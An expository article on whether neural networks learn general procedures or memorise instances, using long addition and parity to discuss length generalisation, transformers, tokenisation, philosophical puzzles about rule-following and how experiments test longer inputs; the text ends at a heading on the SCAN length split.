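# Learning a General Procedure or Memorising Instances: Generalising an Algorithm to Inputs of Any Length

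## Algorithms, input length and the networks under discussion

Length generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in its training. Researchers study it mostly in neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from training on examples. It matters because many tasks follow a rule that works for inputs of any length. A person who can do long addition can add numbers of any length, given enough paper and time, but a person who has only memorised a list of sums cannot answer one that is missing from the list. A network that adds three-digit numbers without error could be like either person, and its score on those numbers does not show which. Its answers on longer numbers are more informative, so much of the research consists of training networks on short inputs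 and testing them on long ones.

### Two algorithms worked by hand

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that gives the right answer to every problem of some kind, however large. *Functions with Infinite domains, Automata, and Regular expressions*, a chapter of an online textbook of theoretical computer science, attributes to the logician Stephen Kleene the description of an algorithm as "a finite answer to an infinite number of questions". Long addition is an example. To add 4,758 and 2,316, one works from the right-hand column to the left, using only the two digits in each column and the carry from the column before.

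| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 and 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 7,074. The same rule applies to every column: add the two digits and the incoming carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry a 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more. A carry left over after the last column becomes an extra digit at the front. Adding two 100-digit numbers means applying this rule 100 times. A carry usually stops after a column or two, but it can continue through every column. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer.

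The second example is parity. The input is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The algorithm stores a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips only when the next symbol is a 1. On the string 10110, the stored bit becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The last value, 1, is the correct answer because the string has three ones. Parity is awkward for any method that works by resemblance, because changing any one bit reverses the answer, so the strings most similar to a given string all have the opposite parity.

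Input length is the number of symbols in the input, though for addition researchers usually count the digits in each number. The binary sum 1011 + 0110 has length 4 under the convention of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026). Both algorithms above take one step per column or per bit, so the number of steps is proportional to the length. The number of steps grows faster for other tasks; schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications.

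As the input gets longer, the instructions stay the same size, and so does the running memory, which is one carry or one parity bit. Only the number of steps and, for addition, the written answer grow with the input. *Loops and infinity* (2019), a chapter from an earlier version of the same textbook, lists what an algorithm needs in general: finite instructions, a small internal state, working memory without a fixed limit, a way to reach the right place in that memory, and a way to repeat instructions and to stop. This is Alan Turing's 1936 model, which he based on a human clerk following rules with as much scratch paper as the job required. Neural networks have only some of these parts, and which ones they have depends on the design.

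For inputs of any single length, a table of answers can replace an algorithm. Parity needs 1,024 rows for 10-bit inputs and about 10³⁰ for 100-bit inputs, and adding two 20-digit numbers would take nearly 10⁴⁰ rows, so the table soon becomes too large to store even though it is still possible in principle. An *instance* is one input with its correct output, such as 4,758 + 2,316 = 7,074. A *procedure* is an algorithm in the sense above, correct at every length. Researchers disagree about what it takes for a network to have a procedure.

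### Training on examples

A network starts with random weights. Each training step gives it an input, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training often takes millions of these steps. The *training distribution* determines which examples appear and how often. Researchers then test the network on examples from the same distribution that they held back from training, and count how many it gets right. The strictest measure is *exact match*, which counts an answer as wrong if even one digit is wrong.

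In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained networks to add numbers of up to three digits. They generated each problem by drawing a result between 0 and 999 and then a pair of numbers with that sum, and they held out 500 problems for testing. The five best versions of one design solved all 500. This is a real achievement, since none of the 500 had appeared in training, but it is a limited one. Only about 500,000 such problems exist, and a full training run draws some 51 million examples, so the networks see almost every neighbouring problem many times. No four-digit number appears in training or testing, so the result doesn't show whether the networks can add longer numbers.

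The error that training reduces is measured only on examples from the training distribution. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that a network is therefore not penalised for failing on inputs past a certain length. If it still answers correctly on those inputs, something other than the direct need to fit the data must explain it.

### Recurrent networks

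A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The update is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where hₜ is the new memory, hₜ₋₁ is the old memory and xₜ is the next input symbol. A second function turns the memory into an output. The network applies the same f, with the same weights, at every step, so it can take as many steps as the input has symbols.

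This is very close to the hand algorithm for parity. If training arrives at an f that stores one bit and flips it on each 1, the network will be right on strings of any length. The design also suits addition if the digits arrive in pairs, starting with the units, because the memory then only has to hold the carry. The form of the network does not guarantee that training will find either procedure. A memory of 100 numbers, the size van Rossem and Saxe used in one of their parity networks, can hold much more than one bit, including separate traces of many short training strings.

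The drawback of recurrent networks is that they are slow to train, because they cannot process the positions of a long text in parallel. As *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) explains, a recurrent network needs its memory from after the third symbol to process the fourth, and that memory depends on its memory from after the second, and so on.

### Transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed that bottleneck with the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, the pieces software has cut the text into, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original). The whole sequence then passes through a fixed stack of layers. The original had six layers for reading the input and six for writing the output. Most language models since have kept only the writing half, in which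 each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every permitted position i by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then converts the dot products into positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the key. The output is the weighted average of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original transformer), and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

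Suppose an attention head at the end of the string 10110 weights all five positions equally, and the values are the bits themselves. The head's output is their average, 0.6, which is the proportion of ones. The rest of the network would still have to use this to determine that the number of ones is odd.

A weighted average ignores order, so attention alone cannot distinguish 12 from 21. The usual remedy is a *positional encoding*, a signal that marks each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values computed from the position to each token's vector. They also tried learning a vector for each position and got nearly identical results, but preferred the sine and cosine values because they might work on sequences longer than those in training. Learned vectors would not, because training never adjusts the vectors for positions it does not reach.

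Positional encodings are helpful but not strictly necessary. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains why, using the sequences *abc* and *bac*. In a transformer where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the first position receives only *a* in one sequence and only *b* in the other. The first layer's output at the final position is the same for both sequences, so a single layer cannot distinguish them there. A second layer can, because it also attends to the first layer's output at the first position, which differs between the two.

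A recurrent network performs more steps on a longer input but has to fit everything into a fixed amount of memory. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a transformer as keeping its whole history available, so its memory grows with the input, while the number of layers through which information can pass stays fixed. A Turing machine can both repeat its steps and use more memory as the input grows, whereas a recurrent network can do only the first and a single pass through a transformer only the second.

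A transformer regains a kind of loop when it produces output, because it generates one token at a time and each new token joins the input for the next pass. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with counting. Given 2 and 5, the network should output 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. One method is to look up the two endpoints and the latest output at each pass. If there is no output yet, the network writes the first endpoint; if the latest output equals the second endpoint, it stops; otherwise, it writes the next number. Each pass involves the same small amount of work, and a longer count takes more passes.

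### How numbers become tokens

A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. How numbers are split into tokens matters, and it has varied a good deal. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the older practice, in which software built its list of tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring characters in a large body of text. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, this split numbers arbitrarily, so that one three-digit number could be a single token and the next number two.

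Later models split numbers more regularly. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show that GPT-4o splits numbers into groups of up to three digits and Gemini 2.5 Pro splits them into single digits; the scheme for Anthropic's Claude models is not public. According to *IGC* (2025), a paper on fitting a calculator into a language model, Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left and leaves any remainder at the right-hand end. A 20-digit number is therefore 20 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for Llama 3.1 8B.

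Grouping digits in threes from the left can misalign the columns of a sum. It cuts 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 into 352, 945 and 6, but their sum, 11831536, into 118, 315 and 36. The 830 counts ten-thousands, while the 118 counts hundred-thousands. When Singh and Strouse aligned the groups by adding commas (8,302,080), GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven to nine digits rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well, which suggests that the gain came from the grouping rather than the familiar look of commas. The models tested dated from March 2023, and the gap was already smaller for GPT-4, but a wrong sum may still reflect how the digits were grouped.

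Tokens also determine how much a network must work out at once. Baeumel and colleagues note that for 347 + 231, a model with whole-number tokens must produce 578 in a single pass, while a digit-by-digit model has three passes. In their experiment, the best digit-by-digit networks were perfect and the best whole-number networks averaged 85.3%. They attribute the difference mainly to how the output is split into tokens. Their training curves support this, but the final scores support it less clearly, because the best networks with digit tokens in only the input or only the output did about equally well (98.9% and 98.6%).

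Digit order also causes trouble. A language model ordinarily writes a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so the first digit it writes may depend on the rightmost column. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by writing every number backwards.

*Written steps*, also called a scratchpad or chain of thought, are intermediate results that a model writes before its answer, such as the digit and carry for each column of a sum. Each token the model writes returns as input, so the bottom layer can use a result from the top layer, and the model can make more passes through its layers for a longer problem.

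### From 20 digits to 100

Suppose a network has trained on sums of up to 20 digits and gets every held-out sum of that size right. Given two 100-digit numbers, it will still produce an answer, because the same weights can run on a longer row of tokens. But it now has to add 100 columns instead of at most 20, and a carry may have to travel five times as far. Attention has to pick out the right digits from many more tokens, and most of the positions never appeared in training. What would make the same weights give the right answer at this length?

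## What separates a general procedure from stored instances

A network that trains on 20-digit sums and then adds 100-digit numbers correctly cannot be looking up whole answers, because a table of all the answers would be too large to exist. It is harder to say what the network does instead, and harder still to say what a network that fails is missing.

### Counting the entries

A lookup table is a finite list of inputs and outputs, with an instruction to find the matching input and return its output. An input that is not on the list gets no answer. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table of their sums needs 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. For *n*-digit numbers the count is (9 × 10ⁿ⁻¹)², which is 8.1 × 10³⁹ at 20 digits and 8.1 × 10¹⁹⁹ at 100. Each extra digit makes the table 100 times larger but adds only one column to long addition.

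A table of sums can be made smaller by using regularities in addition. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, the three-digit table needs only 405,450 entries, just over half the original number. Working column by column shrinks it much further. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Long addition consists of a table of those cases and a loop that moves from column to column. So a procedure can contain a table, provided the table stays the same size however long the input is.

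Procedures can be memorised, just as instances can. A child who learns long addition by rote has memorised a procedure. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) list algorithms among the things a model can memorise, along with facts and passages of text. They describe memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation, and find no clear line between memorisation and generalisation. For questions about input length, the narrower distinction between storing answers and storing a method for producing them is enough.

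### One machine for all lengths, or one for each

Computer science makes this contrast more precise by distinguishing *uniform* from *non-uniform* computation. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit for 10-bit inputs cannot take an 11-bit one. Handling every length therefore requires an infinite family of circuits, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. The computation is uniform if one finite description covers all lengths, such as a single program that takes inputs of any length, or one that prints Cₙ when given *n*. It is non-uniform if there is no such description.

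A task can have a correct circuit for each input length even if no algorithm solves it at every length. As long as each input has a definite answer, a circuit for one length can store the whole table of answers for that length. Suppose we number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the correct answer to every input of length *n* be 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. All inputs of a given length then have the same answer, so for each length there is a correct circuit that always outputs that answer. But an algorithm that gave the correct answer at every length, or built the correct circuit for each length, could be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

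The same gap exists with neural networks. A researcher could train one network on five-digit sums, another on six-digit sums and another on seven-digit sums, get perfect scores from each, and learn nothing about eight-digit sums. A single network that uses the same weights for every length is closer to a uniform computation, but it can still have parts that serve only certain lengths, such as the learned position vectors described earlier.

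### A table that holds a conversation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that converses entirely by lookup. Its programmers have listed every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its next line. It repeats this after each new sentence, matching everything typed so far. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

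Block roughly estimated that the list would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not think this mattered, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible. He also considered a revised definition that requires the machine to respond sensibly without exponential growth in resources. He replied that this revision concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

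The most relevant objection to Block's machine is that it stores only an hour's worth of replies and fails after that. Block replied that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. His imagined opponent then cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that our mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length, and that boredom, limited memory and death are interferences. Without these interferences, a person could go on indefinitely, but the machine would still run out of replies. Block accepted this, but added that nobody can state the idealisation without first distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, which requires theorising about what happens inside the person.

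McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objected that a giant table need not be trivial. An automatic process could transform an intelligent program into a table, which would then be an optimised version of that program, "with the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". Similarly, a programmer can run long addition on all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and save the results. Although a procedure produced every entry, the table has no entry for 1,000 + 1,000. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. An addition table can also be identified by its behaviour, if someone tests it on numbers one digit longer than those it covers.

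Every physical computer has a limit, as does a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, points out that a program that can represent numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1, and that a finite limit of this kind therefore does not distinguish a system that follows rules from one that doesn't. To go past its limit, the calculator needs more memory, which can be blank because the same instructions will fill it, whereas a lookup table needs the new answers themselves, which something else has to work out.

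### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, shows that a finite record of answers can fit more than one function. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every past answer fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that matches what they meant.

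Pointing to an instruction in the person's head doesn't help, because the sceptic can give the instruction a quus-like reading too. What the person would answer if asked is evidence only for numbers they could handle, and the sceptic can move the threshold beyond those. Comparing the person to an adding machine doesn't help either, because a machine is also finite and can break, according to the summary of Kripke's reply in the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*.

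David Lewis answered that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction" because it needs an extra clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Paul Boghossian, raises the difficulty that Lewis's notion of naturalness applies to properties of things, such as electric charge, and it is not obvious how it would rank mathematical functions.

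Quus matches addition only below some threshold, but a short program can compute it for inputs of every length. A network that had learned quus would therefore have a general procedure for the wrong function, so we have to name the function before asking whether a network has a procedure for it. If the threshold lies within the lengths the network can process, a test will find it. Where several rules agree on the same examples, learning theorists ask which one training will select. Kripke's question remains open for networks only if the threshold lies beyond every possible test, and in that case it is equally open for people.

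### Slips

Someone can know long multiplication and still make mistakes. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires 400. If this person gets one product in a hundred wrong and makes no other errors, they will solve about 85% of the four-digit problems and about 2% of the 20-digit ones. Judged by answers alone, they would seem to know how to multiply numbers only up to some length between four and 20 digits.

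Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. In these terms, the person above has the competence to multiply numbers of any length, but their performance worsens as the numbers get longer. The usual evidence for such a claim is that the person can state the method, makes scattered errors, and finds and corrects many of them on a second pass.

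The distinction is easy to abuse, as Kripke's sceptic shows. To call 5 a slip, one must already have decided that the person means plus. If they mean quus, then 5 is right and 125 is the slip. The philosopher Jared Warren tries to avoid this circle by identifying meaning addition with a stable tendency to give the sum in normal conditions. These conditions exclude drunkenness, exhaustion and the like, and the share of wrong sums must approach zero as the questions accumulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this still doesn't exclude someone who means another function and reliably gets it wrong. That possibility is strange for a person but ordinary for a network, whose training may have taught it almost anything that fits the data. An experimenter who excuses a wrong answer as a performance error therefore needs a reason other than wanting to credit the network with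 the rule.

### Rules that are nearly right

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network to add nine-digit numbers and reached 99% accuracy. They measured accuracy digit by digit and gave the network the correct earlier digits of the answer when it predicted each one. They noted that a network could score well without learning the addition algorithm, either by adding each column and ignoring carries or by memorising all sums of two-digit numbers and splitting longer numbers into two-digit blocks. They wrote that they did not know how much their network relied on memorisation and could not find out by training and testing it on the same kind of sums.

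Both of those shortcuts would fall well short of 99%, since a carry arrives at about half of all columns. A slightly better shortcut would get about 99.5% of digits right at any length. It calculates the carry into each column from only the two columns to its right, ignoring any carry from further away. It goes wrong only when the digits in both of those columns add up to 9 and a carry comes in behind them, as in 4,999 + 5,001, where it gives 9,000 instead of 10,000. With random digits this happens at about one column in 200. The share of completely correct sums is therefore about 92% at 20 digits, 64% at 100 and 1% at 1,000.

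This rule is uniform because it has a short, fixed description and runs on inputs of any length, but it isn't a procedure for addition. Unlike a tired person, it fails on the same sums every time, and all of those sums have long carries.

A patchwork of heuristics is a looser case. A model might add numbers using one rule for sums without carries, another for round numbers and some memorised answers. Researchers have reported such collections inside language models. Correct algorithms also have special cases, so a patchwork is not defective in itself, but it is a problem if its rules cover only the inputs that appeared in training. Block considered a similar hybrid for conversation, a modest table plus a bag of tricks, and observed that the tricks delay the explosion in the table's size but don't prevent it.

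### Copying beyond the training values

The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a general reason to expect certain networks to miss the rule, even when the rule is just to copy the input. He trained a network with three layers of ten units (input, middle and output) to copy ten-bit strings. It succeeded when trained on all 1,024 strings. When it was trained only on strings ending in 0, which are the even numbers in binary, and then given a string of ones, it copied the first nine and wrote 0 at the end. Changing the number of units, the number of layers or the speed of learning made no difference. People who see a few such examples almost always copy the last 1 too.

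The explanation is in the training rule. At each step,

change in a weight = learning rate × error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

The last input unit was always at 0 in training, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The last output unit's target was always 0, so it learned to produce 0. What the other nine output units learned could not affect it, because the learning rule adjusts the weights into each output unit independently of the other outputs. Marcus calls the set of inputs made up entirely of feature values seen in training the *training space*, and argues that networks of this type cannot extend a rule like copying outside it. More examples of the same kind don't help. A recurrent network in which each word has its own unit learned "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", but did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

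Marcus grants that the network's answer is a reasonable induction, because the last digit was 0 in every training example, but he objects that people infer something different. In the chapter *Relations between Variables* (2003), he describes the human inference as an operation on a variable. Someone who has learned *f*(*x*) = *x* can apply it to any value of *x*, familiar or not, and looking up an entry in a table does not count as applying such a rule.

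The same chapter adds, however, that a network can copy every number, including numbers it was not trained on, if it represents the whole number by the activity of a single unit, with a single connection of weight 1 to the output. But such a network can compute only functions of the form *f*(*x*) = *mx* + *b*, so it could never learn arbitrary pairings like those in a telephone directory. Marcus concludes that networks can implement rules, and that whether they do depends heavily on how they represent the input.

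Defenders of neural networks also attributed the failure to the coding, but drew a more hopeful lesson. A network carries over what it has learned to a new input if that input activates some of the same units as the old ones. Marcus's coding gave the final 1 its own unit, so there was no overlap. Sharing weights removes this obstacle. A recurrent network that copies one bit at a time uses the same weights at every step, so training on a 1 in the third place also trains it for a 1 in the tenth. Transformers likewise apply the same weights at every position. Marcus's proof covers networks in which each connection learns independently, so it does not cover these designs as a whole. It does still apply to a learned vector for a position that never appeared in training, because that vector is also an untrained unit.

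### From success to a procedure

When a network does well on long inputs, it is tempting to argue:

1. The network answers correctly on inputs longer than any it trained on.
2. Stored instances cannot supply those answers.
3. A network that does not rely on stored instances has the procedure.
4. Therefore the network has the procedure.

A test on long inputs covers only the inputs that someone tried. Random sums seldom contain long carries, so the two-column rule above would pass a test of ten random 20-digit sums almost half the time. With a large language model, the tester may not know which inputs are new to the model. Hartmann and colleagues observe that a correct response to a factual question does not show whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or had memorised it.

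The claim about stored instances is the strongest of the three. At 100 digits, a table of whole sums is physically impossible. Block's thought experiment assumes unlimited storage, which no real network has. But the claim applies only to storing whole answers. Stored pieces, such as two-digit sums, can be recombined at any length and will get many digits right.

A network that does not rely on stored instances may still not have learned the general procedure. It could instead have a rule that works only up to a certain length, a patchwork of narrower rules, or a procedure for a quus-like function, which matches the intended function on some inputs but differs on others. Success on long inputs supports the more modest conclusion that the network has some method that uses the structure of the task and works over the range tested. How much more one can infer depends on how hard the test inputs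 were.

### From failure to no procedure

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. The network gives wrong answers on long inputs.
2. A system that has the procedure gives right answers on inputs of every length.
3. Therefore the network does not have the procedure.

A model may get long inputs wrong for reasons that have little to do with length or addition. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums without changing its weights, so its lower score without them was partly due to how the numbers were presented.

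A procedure, as a mathematical object, can give right answers at every length, but no person or machine that carries it out can. Applied strictly, the requirement would mean that no person can do long multiplication and no calculator can add. Loosening it brings back the problem of excuses, since one could also say that the three-digit table has the rule and has merely run out of room. Such an excuse counts only if more memory, time or care would make the answers right without anyone supplying new ones. That is true of the calculator and of a person who slips, but not of the table or of Marcus's copying network, which would keep writing 0 at the end however long it ran.

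Failure on long inputs is good evidence against a general procedure when the errors are systematic and persist despite extra resources, but weak evidence when the errors are scattered and become rarer with checking.

### A graded definition

Having the procedure is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, judged separately on range, mechanism and errors. Range is the input length up to which the answers stay correct, on the hardest inputs as well as typical ones. Mechanism is whether the same instructions produce the answers at all of those lengths. Errors can come from a missing stored answer, a wrong rule, too little memory, or slips in carrying out a correct rule. The cases above compare as follows.

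| Case | Range | One mechanism for all lengths? | Cause of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of three-digit sums | Three digits | No, each length needs new entries | Missing answers |
| Block's conversation machine | One hour | No, each extra turn needs new entries | Missing answers |
| Eight-digit calculator | Eight digits | Yes | Shortage of memory |
| Quus, judged as addition | Both numbers below 57 | Yes | Rule for another function |
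| Two-column carry rule | All sums up to two digits, most up to 100 | Yes | Wrong rule for long carries |
| Marcus's copying network | Ten-bit strings ending in 0 | No, each position has its own weights | Wrong rule for the last position |
| Person doing long multiplication | Declines gradually with length | Yes | Slips |

The columns can vary independently. The calculator has a much shorter range than the two-column rule has on typical sums, yet only the calculator carries out addition. An experimenter can measure range by testing longer and harder inputs. The pattern of errors gives some indication of their cause, but identifying the mechanism may require examining the weights.

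## How generalisation to longer inputs is tested

Researchers train a network on inputs up to some length *n*, test it on longer ones and plot its accuracy against length. They repeat the experiment with several random seeds, because the initial weights and the order of the examples can change the result. In 2014, Zaremba and Sutskever could not tell how much their network relied on memorisation, even though they had kept every test problem out of training. As a remedy, they suggested creating "a big discrepancy between the training and test data". Making the test inputs longer is the simplest way to do this.

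### One experiment in detail

The experiments in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* follow this design closely. A looped transformer passes its input through the same few layers repeatedly. The main task is binary addition. In training, both numbers have fewer than 20 digits, and each network trains for 100,000 steps of 64 examples each. The test uses lengths from 20 to 60 digits in steps of five. An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly and the network puts the end token, which marks the end of the answer, in the right place. The experimenters trained networks from 32 random starts for addition and from 18 for each of three other tasks.

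Each run gives a curve of accuracy against input length, and several numbers summarise the curves. Looped transformers that always trained with 20 passes through their layers averaged 34.2% accuracy over the nine test lengths. Their frontier, the longest tested length at which the runs averaged at least 90%, was 25 digits. The curve is more informative than the average because a network could average about 33% by getting every sum right at three lengths and none at the other six, or by getting a third of the sums right at every length.

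The 34.2% also comes from lenient scoring. The network was marked right if it produced the correct answer after any number of passes, up to two more than the number of digits, and only someone who already knows the answer can pick the number that works. A user would get the accuracy measured with 20 passes every time, which was 17.8%.

Training runs that look equally good on short inputs can differ widely on long ones. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that runs can even split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, in which case the mean may not be close to any run's actual score. Researchers also usually save several versions of a network during training and have to choose which to test. If they pick the version that does best on 60-digit sums, those sums are no longer a fair test, because they were used to select the weights. *Exact-Solution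 Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) chose versions by their accuracy at length 51, the longest in training, and only then tested them at lengths up to 511.

### Scoring long answers

Exact match is harder to achieve on longer answers. If each digit is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, an answer of *k* digits is entirely right with probability *p*ᵏ. With 99% accuracy per digit, a 50-digit answer is entirely right about 60% of the time.

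| Accuracy per digit | 10 digits | 20 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

Exact match can fall steadily as answers get longer, even if the network handles each digit equally well at every length. Per-digit accuracy can overstate success. A network that gets 99% of digits right, with independent errors, still gets about four in ten 50-digit answers wrong.

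The formula depends on errors in different digits being independent. With one digit in a hundred wrong, a 50-digit answer contains half a wrong digit on average. If no answer contains more than one wrong digit, half of the answers are wrong. If the wrong digits fill whole answers, only 1% of the answers are wrong. Exact match could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 99%, so a researcher has to measure it directly. Hou and Zhou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested language models on tasks that repeat one operation many times, and rejected independence for every model and task. Accuracy fell faster with length than the formula predicts.

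Tests that score each digit separately also often give the network the correct earlier digits, which is called teacher forcing. Zaremba and Sutskever did this, and so do the addition tests in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026). An early mistake then cannot affect the later digits, as it could if the network continued from its own output. Partial credit can also give a high score to an answer that is badly wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too small.

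For parity the two scores are the same, because the answer is a single bit. A network that guesses gets about half of the strings right, so a score of 50% means complete failure.

### Kinds of longer input

An addition problem can be made longer by adding digits to each number or by adding more numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*. They trained transformers on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, then tested them on 1,000 problems for every combination of number count and digit length, up to 30 of each. Their best design kept a median exact match of at least 90% up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Two designs that wrote out the same steps but used other positional encodings failed completely by 13 numbers of 13 digits.

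Inputs can also grow by becoming more deeply nested. The expression ((3 + 5) × 2) − 4 is more deeply nested than 3 + 5, and Zaremba and Sutskever controlled nesting separately from the number of digits. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, increased only the length. They tested networks on strings of brackets ten times longer than those in training but nested no more deeply, so the networks had to process many more symbols while the maximum number of open brackets to remember stayed the same.

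The number of steps can also grow while the answer stays the same size. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), networks learn to track five items through two to ten swaps, and the answer still contains five items when there are more swaps. Tests of large language models seldom separate these quantities. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that the text in its tasks usually gets longer as the amount of computation rises.

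### Other things that change with length

A 60-digit sum puts some digits at positions that never occurred in training. To measure how much this matters, experimenters can add filler tokens to short training inputs, so that the network trains on later positions while the problems stay small. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, did this with a transformer that had to look up facts about coloured shapes. After training on lists of up to eight shapes, it averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. Further training with filler tokens raised this to 57.5%, so unfamiliar positions explain about a third of the errors on longer lists.

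Longer sums contain more carries, but long chains of carries are still rare in random sums. Once a column produces a carry, the chance that the next ten columns each add up to 9, and so pass it along, is one in ten billion. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, built a test set with at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain. Their networks had trained first on sums of up to ten digits, then on their own answers to gradually longer ones, up to 19 digits. Networks that wrote the units first were nearly perfect on every chain length, but those that wrote numbers in the usual order dropped to 80% on chains of 20 carries, a weakness that a test on random sums would probably have missed.

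Changing the number base helps separate the effect of carries from the effect of input length. The same number can have more digits in base 6 than in base 8, and the pattern of carries changes too. In the arithmetic experiments of *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), the amount of training data networks needed correlated strongly with a measure of how far carries spread (a rank correlation of 0.94) but only weakly with input length (0.32).

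Another control is to compare only inputs of similar difficulty. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports separate scores for sequences below a fixed level of complexity. These sequences become rarer with length and then disappear, so the comparison works only slightly beyond the training range. The comparison is cleaner for parity, because adding zeros lengthens the string without adding flips of the stored bit.

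Longer inputs usually require longer outputs. A language model may reach its output limit before it finishes, an objection that critics raised against tests on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Even without a limit, a network has to end its answer in the right place, which mattered a great deal in an early test of length generalisation.

### The length split of SCAN

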